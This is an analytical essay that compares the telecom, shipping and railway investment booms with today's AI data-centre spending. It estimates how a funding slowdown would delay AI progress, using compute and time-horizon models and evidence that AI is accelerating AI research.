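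Prices fell steeply once the new networks opened. A year's lease of a standard high-capacity line between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million in early 2000 and $200,000 two years later, according to Light Reading. HispanicAd's *Bandwidth Glut Looming For Telecom Industry* (January 2001) reported that large carriers were negotiating price cuts of 47% to 72%. Better equipment was also making data much cheaper to carry, so falling prices did not prove there was a glut. The effect on revenue was more informative. If traffic doubles in a year and the price falls by 60%, revenue drops by a fifth, a serious problem for a company that borrowed expecting rapid growth.

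### When each signal appeared

| Signal | Public by | Relative to the share price peak, March 2000 | Relative to Nortel's warning, February 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers lending to start-ups | 1998 | Over a year before | Over two years before |
| Traffic only doubling each year | October 1998 | 17 months before | 28 months before |
| Bankruptcy of a carrier with a large supplier loan | October 2000 | 7 months after | 4 months before |
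| Steep cuts in bandwidth prices | January 2001 | 10 months after | 1 month before |
| Reports that 5% of fibre was in use | June 2001 | 15 months after | 4 months after |

People inside the industry could have seen some of this earlier. Outsiders got their early warnings from measurements of demand and financing, while prices and idle capacity mostly confirmed what shareholders had already learned. High GPU rents in 2026 therefore offer little reassurance about data centres that will not open until 2028. The drawback of the early signals was that they came too soon, as technology shares kept rising for well over a year after the traffic figures appeared.

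The crash fits a strong feedback loop. Traffic roughly doubled again in both 2001 and 2002, by Odlyzko's estimates, while equipment orders collapsed. Nortel's chief executive blamed investors for sharply cutting funding to carriers, according to Internet News' *Nortel 2Q Loss Expected to Reach $1.5 Billion*. But investors were also correcting a mistaken forecast of demand, so we can't tell from a fall in spending while use keeps growing how much of the earlier spending came from the loop and how much from the mistake.

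### Why real demand can lead to too many ships

Telecom companies got demand wrong, but an industry can also overbuild when demand really has risen. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson, 2015) examines ships that carry dry cargo such as coal, iron ore and grain. When ships were earning a lot, second-hand ships became expensive and owners ordered many new ones. People who bought ships at those times tended to get poor returns.

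Greenwood and Hanson explain this with two mistakes. Owners expect high earnings to last longer than they do, and they underestimate how many ships their rivals will order in response to the same earnings. In a made-up example of the second mistake, ten owners have 100 ships between them, and each ship needs to earn $5 million a year to cover its cost. Trade grows permanently, and earnings rise to $9 million per ship. Every extra ship lowers all ships' earnings by $0.2 million, so the owners can add 20 ships before earnings fall to $5 million. Each owner orders four, expecting the other nine to order 16 between them, but the others order 36. The fleet grows by 40 ships, and earnings fall to $1 million per ship, although trade is just as strong as everyone expected.

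Construction time makes the mistake easier, because owners keep seeing high earnings while their new ships are still being built. Kalouptsidi (2014) estimates in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* that ship prices would be lower without construction delays, which lengthen when many owners order at once.

Poor returns after a boom could also occur because investors knowingly accept lower returns when they feel confident. Greenwood and Hanson find that fairly small errors in owners' expectations can account for large swings in prices and investment, so their explanation doesn't require owners to be foolish. However, their model can fit the data without ruling out the possibility that investors knowingly accepted lower returns.

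The lesson for AI is to add up the companies' plans and compare the total with the expected market. If five cloud companies each build for 30% of the market, together they are building for 150% of it, even if each has forecast its size correctly. American telecom would have failed this check. A consultant told Light Reading that a national market could support four or five large carriers, and there were 16 to 18. Like a race between companies, failing the check is evidence of overbuilding but not necessarily of self-reinforcing expectations.

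### Railways that paid

These tests would have shown several of the same warning signs in British railways in the 1830s, yet investors did well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes how railway shares soared in 1835 and 1836 and then fell. At the peak, investors had committed more than 8% of a year's national income on the evidence of a few early lines. Final costs were about double the estimates.

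Good economists were sceptical about the railways. In 1836 John Stuart Mill thought it absurd that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could be profitable, and in 1837 John Ramsay McCulloch doubted that half the projects would give a decent return. For years, share prices seemed to support their doubts. By January 1840, shareholders had put £18.0 million into a large group of lines, excluding the three best established, but their shares were worth only £14.9 million.

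By the end of 1843 both railways that Mill had doubted were paying very well. The average return on railway shareholders' capital was 4.4% that year and 5.1% the next, when government bonds yielded about 3%. A shareholder in the London and Southampton who had bought every new share on offer had paid in £95.5 and owned shares worth £172. By late 1844 the dividends were nearly 10% a year on the money paid in. Most railways did less well, and average returns were far below the 10% to 15% dividends that promoters had promised.

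The sceptics' reasoning was sound, and they were right about costs, but the railways were profitable because the promoters' forecasts of demand proved accurate. This was partly luck, because the errors in their method cancelled out. They expected most passengers to travel the whole length of a line, but many used the stations in between. Construction continued through a depression because shareholders had promised to pay for their shares in instalments. Steady spending after share prices fell was therefore weak evidence of confidence, as it would be for AI companies with large purchase commitments.

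Whether this was a false alarm depends on what the alarm was meant to predict. The investment manager Jeremy Grantham studied 28 manias and found that prices returned to trend in all of them. Odlyzko points out that railway shares would count as a bubble by that test, since they were back to trend by the early 1840s, although people who kept their shares made money. Their success encouraged investors to put about twice as much into railways later in the 1840s, with dismal results.

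### Combining the signals

Since no single signal is reliable, an analyst has to combine several. One way is to compare two hypotheses, that demand (present or correctly foreseen) justifies most of the spending, and that reflexive momentum accounts for most of it. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it if demand is responsible divided by the chance of seeing it if momentum is. A ratio above 1 favours demand. If the signals are independent under each hypothesis,

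final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

All the numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for the AI industry.

| Signal | Chance if demand | Chance if momentum | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue is growing fast | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Rents are above the cost of supply | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Suppliers lend to customers | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |
| Companies rely heavily on outside finance | 60% | 90% | 2/3 |

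An analyst who starts from even odds and sees all four gets 1 × 3 × 2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 2, which means odds of two to one in favour of demand, or a probability of 67%.

This calculation counts some evidence twice. Start-ups can spend investors' money on both AI services and chip rentals, which raises revenue and rents together. So high rents are more likely in a momentum boom when revenue is growing fast, say 80% instead of 40%. If high rents are also 80% likely when spending follows real demand, the ratio for rents, given the revenue growth, is 0.8/0.8 = 1. Rents then add no evidence, and the final odds fall to 1 × 3 × 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1, which puts the analyst back at 50%.

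The two financing signals also overlap, since easy credit encourages both supplier loans and other borrowing. If outside finance also adds no evidence once the analyst knows about the supplier loans, the odds become 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. Ignoring a shared cause can therefore make the estimate too high or too low. The best remedy is to measure something the shared cause doesn't affect, such as rents paid by customers who fund themselves from their own sales. Those rents would be separate evidence because investors' money could not have raised the customers' budgets.

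The timing of price cuts in the telecom boom also affects how much an analyst can infer from their absence. Suppose steep price cuts appear before spending turns in 20% of momentum booms, and at the same stage in 10% of demand-led ones. The absence of steep cuts is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, times as likely in a demand-led boom as in a momentum boom, which barely changes the odds. An analyst who treated stable prices as strong evidence of demand would have been reassured for most of the telecom boom.

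The ratios have to be estimated from a small number of past booms. If suppliers lent to customers in four of five momentum booms and two of five demand-led ones, the ratio is 1/2, as in the table. If they lent in three of the demand-led booms, the ratio would be 3/4 and the final probability of demand would be 69% instead of 60%. If they lent in only one, the ratio would be 1/4 and the probability 43%. Reclassifying a single boom could change the ratios by as much, and the classification can depend on when it is made, since British railways looked like a failure in 1840 and a success in 1845.

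## What each answer implies for the speed of AI development

When American telecom spending collapsed in 2001, internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year because the networks were already in the ground. AI progress may be more sensitive to a fall in investment. Developers have improved their models partly by using several times more computing power each year, so progress could slow even if all the existing machines kept running. How much it would slow depends on how much of the progress comes from added computing power, and researchers disagree about that.

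### How spending becomes capability

Developers use computing to train models, to run experiments that look for better training methods, and to run finished models for customers and their own staff. Experiments probably take much more than training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in one calculation that a tenth of OpenAI's research computing goes to training. The three uses compete when chips are scarce. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce its costs, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

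Researchers often combine computing and better methods into one quantity:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a developer uses four times as much computing power as last year, and better algorithms and training data triple what it gets from each unit, its effective compute rises 12-fold.

Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3× to 4× a year. The research group Epoch AI put its best guess at 10× a year in early 2026, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50× (*The least understood driver of AI progress*). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests 16× to 60×, but this measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Matching a model is easier than being the first to reach its level, partly because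 a developer can train on a better model's output.

How much of the progress we should credit to computing depends on which estimate of software progress we use. A fourfold annual increase in computing is two doublings, and a 3× software gain is about 1.6 doublings, so computing directly supplies 56% of the growth in effective compute. That share falls to 38% if software improves 10× a year, and to 25% if it improves 60×.

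But software improves partly because computing grows. Developers have to test ideas at large scale, since many that work on small models fail on big ones. Some methods also help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. To do equally well, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as the Transformer in a small training run, and 26 times as much in a run 30 times larger. If most software gains are like this, slower growth in computing would slow them too. The experiment used tiny models, though, and gains from better training data may not depend on scale in the same way. Models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch thinks better data is probably the reason.

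### Turning slower growth into months of delay

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months while computing also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues built a model to work out what would happen to the horizon if computing slowed:

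growth of time horizon = e × (1 + s) × growth of computing

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which efficiency rises when computing for experiments grows by 1%. They estimate e at about 0.45 and, in a related calculation, use 0.95 for s. With those values, a developer with ten times as much research computing would reach a horizon nearly eight times as long. If computing grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

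The relation was tested on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share training methods but differ in the amount of computing, so computing should explain most of the differences in their horizons. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains shrank slightly for the largest models.

Now suppose computing quadruples each year for two years and then only doubles each year, which halves its growth rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time of METR's horizon at about 3.6 months. A milestone ten doublings away would therefore arrive in 36 months if nothing changed. On the slower path, models make 6.7 doublings in the first 24 months, and the other 3.3 take 7.2 months each, so the milestone arrives after 48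 months. The general formula, in months, is

delay = (T − 24) × (1/k − 1)

where T is when the milestone would have arrived and k is the fraction of the old pace that survives the slowdown.

| Share of progress that depends on computing growth | k | Delay if due in 3 years | Due in 4 years | Due in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.50 | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 90% | 0.55 | 10 months | 20 months | 29 months |
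| 38% | 0.81 | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The first row uses the main model from Whitfill and colleagues. The second uses their estimate that progress would slow by 45% if a developer kept hiring researchers at the usual rate. The third assumes that software keeps improving by 10× a year no matter how little computing power is available for experiments, which is probably too optimistic. Milestones due within two years arrive on time in every row.

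The published forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because models would still have further to go when the slowdown began. If each increase in computing also helps less than the last, the delay to one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

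Much of the progress that the forecast placed in the slow period now looks likely to come before it. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take another 2.6 doublings, or less than ten months at the current pace. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed since 2025.

The faster pace also raises doubt about the model. *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted early in 2026 that horizons had gone from growing about 3× a year to about 10×. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable part of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still 10× a year, so the slowdown has not come yet. Horizons are doubling about twice as often as before, but computing has not sped up to match,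 so the link between the two is looser than the model assumes. I trust the table more for the relative size of delays than for their length.

### If demand is real

If users will pay for what companies are building, spending should continue until a physical or financial limit stops it. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing about 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, which, combined with better chips, increased its computing power about 4× a year. The world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

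A developer's computing can grow faster than the world's only if the developer takes a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's triples, they will have 36% after two years and 84% after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch calculates that sustaining 4× growth at that point would require the industry's capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. So even if demand is entirely real, growth in the leading developers' computing will probably slow around 2030 unless spending accelerates a great deal.

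Power and chips may limit AI development sooner than finance does, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, a programme announced when the company's annualised sales were under $9 billion. This is good evidence that lenders are willing, but they would also be willing in a boom driven by self-reinforcing expectations. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed to buy them. Investors who lent without the guarantee, and who get repaid last, wanted 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

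Strong demand can also hold research back for a while. In May 2026 Epoch found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to its list of work on *AI scaling*. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and uses 20 to serve customers and 80 for research. A year later it has 300, but customers need 160. Research gets the remaining 140, which is 75% more than before, even though total computing tripled. Customers' payments help to buy more chips, but these take time to arrive.

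### If momentum dominates

A momentum boom speeds up AI development until the funding stops, because some of the computing capacity built during the boom is used to train better models.

Computing would keep growing even then, because new chips add to a stock that is still young. Suppose the stock has just tripled to 100, so the past year added 67. Suppose also that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, roughly the historical rate, and that no chips retire. The last column converts growth into progress by assuming, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that progress is proportional to the number of times computing doubles.

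| Spending on chips | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Three years' progress, in months at the boom's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising by 70% a year | 247 | 573 | 1,293 | 36 |
| Stays flat | 187 | 299 | 446 | 21 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 143 | 200 | 273 | 14 |
| Falls by 70%, then stays flat | 126 | 160 | 204 | 10 |

The last row shows what would happen if the loop stopped completely in the loop-led industry described earlier, where demand justified only 30 of every 100 spent. The stock of computing would still double in three years, but progress would run at a little over a quarter of its former pace. Even flat spending would slow progress substantially, so AI progress could slow without a crash. Epoch makes a similar point more hopefully, saying there is no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" if spending levels off.

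The table understates the speed of AI development by leaving out software gains that don't need more computing. It also treats the whole stock of computing as available for AI research, which makes progress look faster than it would be. A developer that loses its funding could have less computing even while the world's total grows.

### If the forecasts are right but early

Companies may have judged demand correctly but expected it too soon. They would then stop ordering until demand caught up with capacity. If computing capacity grew at half its usual rate for 18 months and then returned to normal growth, AI development would end up nine months behind. The delay would not keep growing, as it would in a permanent slowdown, and a burst of building afterwards could shorten it.

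The pause could last longer than the error in the forecasts, because suppliers keep getting more out of the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6×, so each unit of computing power did about 77% more agent work. If efficiency kept improving at that rate and demand for agents grew more slowly, the industry could meet that demand for a year without adding a chip. Chip makers that cancelled factories during the pause also could not restore supply within a few months.

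Early on, this case would look just like the end of a momentum boom. The first difference might appear in research budgets. A company that still believes its forecast has a reason to keep experimenting through the pause, while one that based its spending on its share price no longer has a reason to spend. But a company short of cash may have to cut research even if it still believes its forecast.

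### What a crash would do to AI laboratories

Wear and tear would matter little at first, because in a stock that has tripled every year, two thirds of the computing is less than a year old and only about 4% is more than three years old. Chips on order would also keep arriving. For example, the lenders financing Anthropic's leased chips release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment is delivered, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

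If a developer failed, others could still use its machines. If Anthropic stopped paying for those chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy them. At Lake Mariner, one of the data centres built for Anthropic, Google can take over the lease if the intermediary that leases the site stops paying rent. Google does its own AI research and makes large profits from other products, so it could immediately use some of this computing power to develop new models. Government-backed projects might also buy the machines, as they don't depend on users' payments in the same way.

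Lower rents would help some laboratories a great deal. Imagine one that spends $2 billion a quarter on computing for customers and $8 billion on computing for research, with investors supplying $4 billion of the total:

- If investors stop and the laboratory protects its customers, research spending falls from $8 billion to $4 billion. A 40% cut in the budget has become a 50% cut in research.
- If rents also halve, serving customers costs only $1 billion. The remaining $5 billion buys as much as $10 billion did before, so research grows by 25%.
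- If a price war also takes $2 billion of customers' payments, $3 billion is left for research. It buys what $6 billion used to, a cut of 25%.

The second and third cases depend on laboratories being able to rent at the new price. A laboratory that has signed long contracts, as Anthropic has, keeps paying the old price, so a collapse in rents would mostly help Anthropic's rivals.

How much a crash would hurt a laboratory also depends on when it comes. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* cites an "optimistic" projection from December 2025 in which Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, so customers were covering less than half of its costs. If investors had stopped funding it then, Anthropic would have needed to cut most of its research. Now that customers pay for Anthropic's current computing, the same shock would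 hurt OpenAI more, because it still relies on investors. Anthropic would become more exposed later, as its commitments fall due.

Cancelling experiments may do the most lasting harm, because their results would have improved every later model, whereas cancelling a training run loses one model. Whitfill and colleagues model the effect of fewer experiments on software progress as building up over months, so a laboratory could keep releasing good models for a while after its research slows.

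### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these estimates would change if AI did enough of the research itself. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on computing power to slow progress somewhat, and AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have since reached that length.

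In November 2026 METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

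Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

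If progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. (Cotra works at METR but was not part of the study and did not see the redacted material.) Suppose computing and software used to supply one unit of progress each. To raise the total from two units to four with computing's share still at one, software has to supply three, so it must improve three times as fast. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three times, which would take four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so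 the present labour multiplier may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at around 12.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that labour sped up while the growth of computing did not, and progress still doubled. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing for experiments makes extra labour nearly useless. Davidson thinks computing could become a bottleneck later, particularly if many software gains only appear at larger scales. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

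Models' judgement may be a tighter limit for now. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to study is a large part of research, and developers find it hard to train models to do this because nobody can check the answer quickly.

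AI-accelerated research affects the question of data centre spending in two opposing ways. First, it could make progress depend less on new money. In the example above, computing used to supply half of all progress and now supplies a quarter, so halving its growth would directly cut progress by an eighth instead of a quarter. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the gains did not compound. A crash that then halved the pace would leave AI improving at least as fast as before automation.

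The protection is only partial, because AI agents that do research need chips to run. A laboratory that relies on them would lose researchers as well as experiments if it lost computing power, whereas laboratories in the past kept all their staff. However, a glut of computing power would make both cheaper for anyone who could still pay. An investment crash in 2028 could therefore slow AI development much less than one in 2024 would have, provided the idle machines ended up with organisations doing research.

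Data centre spending could create the demand that justifies it. Epoch finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. The chips doing this work are in use and may be very productive. But the work brings in no revenue from end users, since OpenAI is its own customer and investors cover much of the bill. It counts as real demand only if the resulting models earn enough from users to justify the spending while the chips are still worth running.

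Until that happens, the prospect of faster research can also strengthen the expectations that drive spending. Investors who believe that AI will soon improve itself have a reason to fund computing far ahead of sales, and a developer's claim that its research is accelerating may raise its valuation before any customer pays more. It would be a useful test if one laboratory cut its computing budget for reasons unrelated to its research. If its models kept improving at nearly the same rate, progress would have become less dependent on the spending boom.
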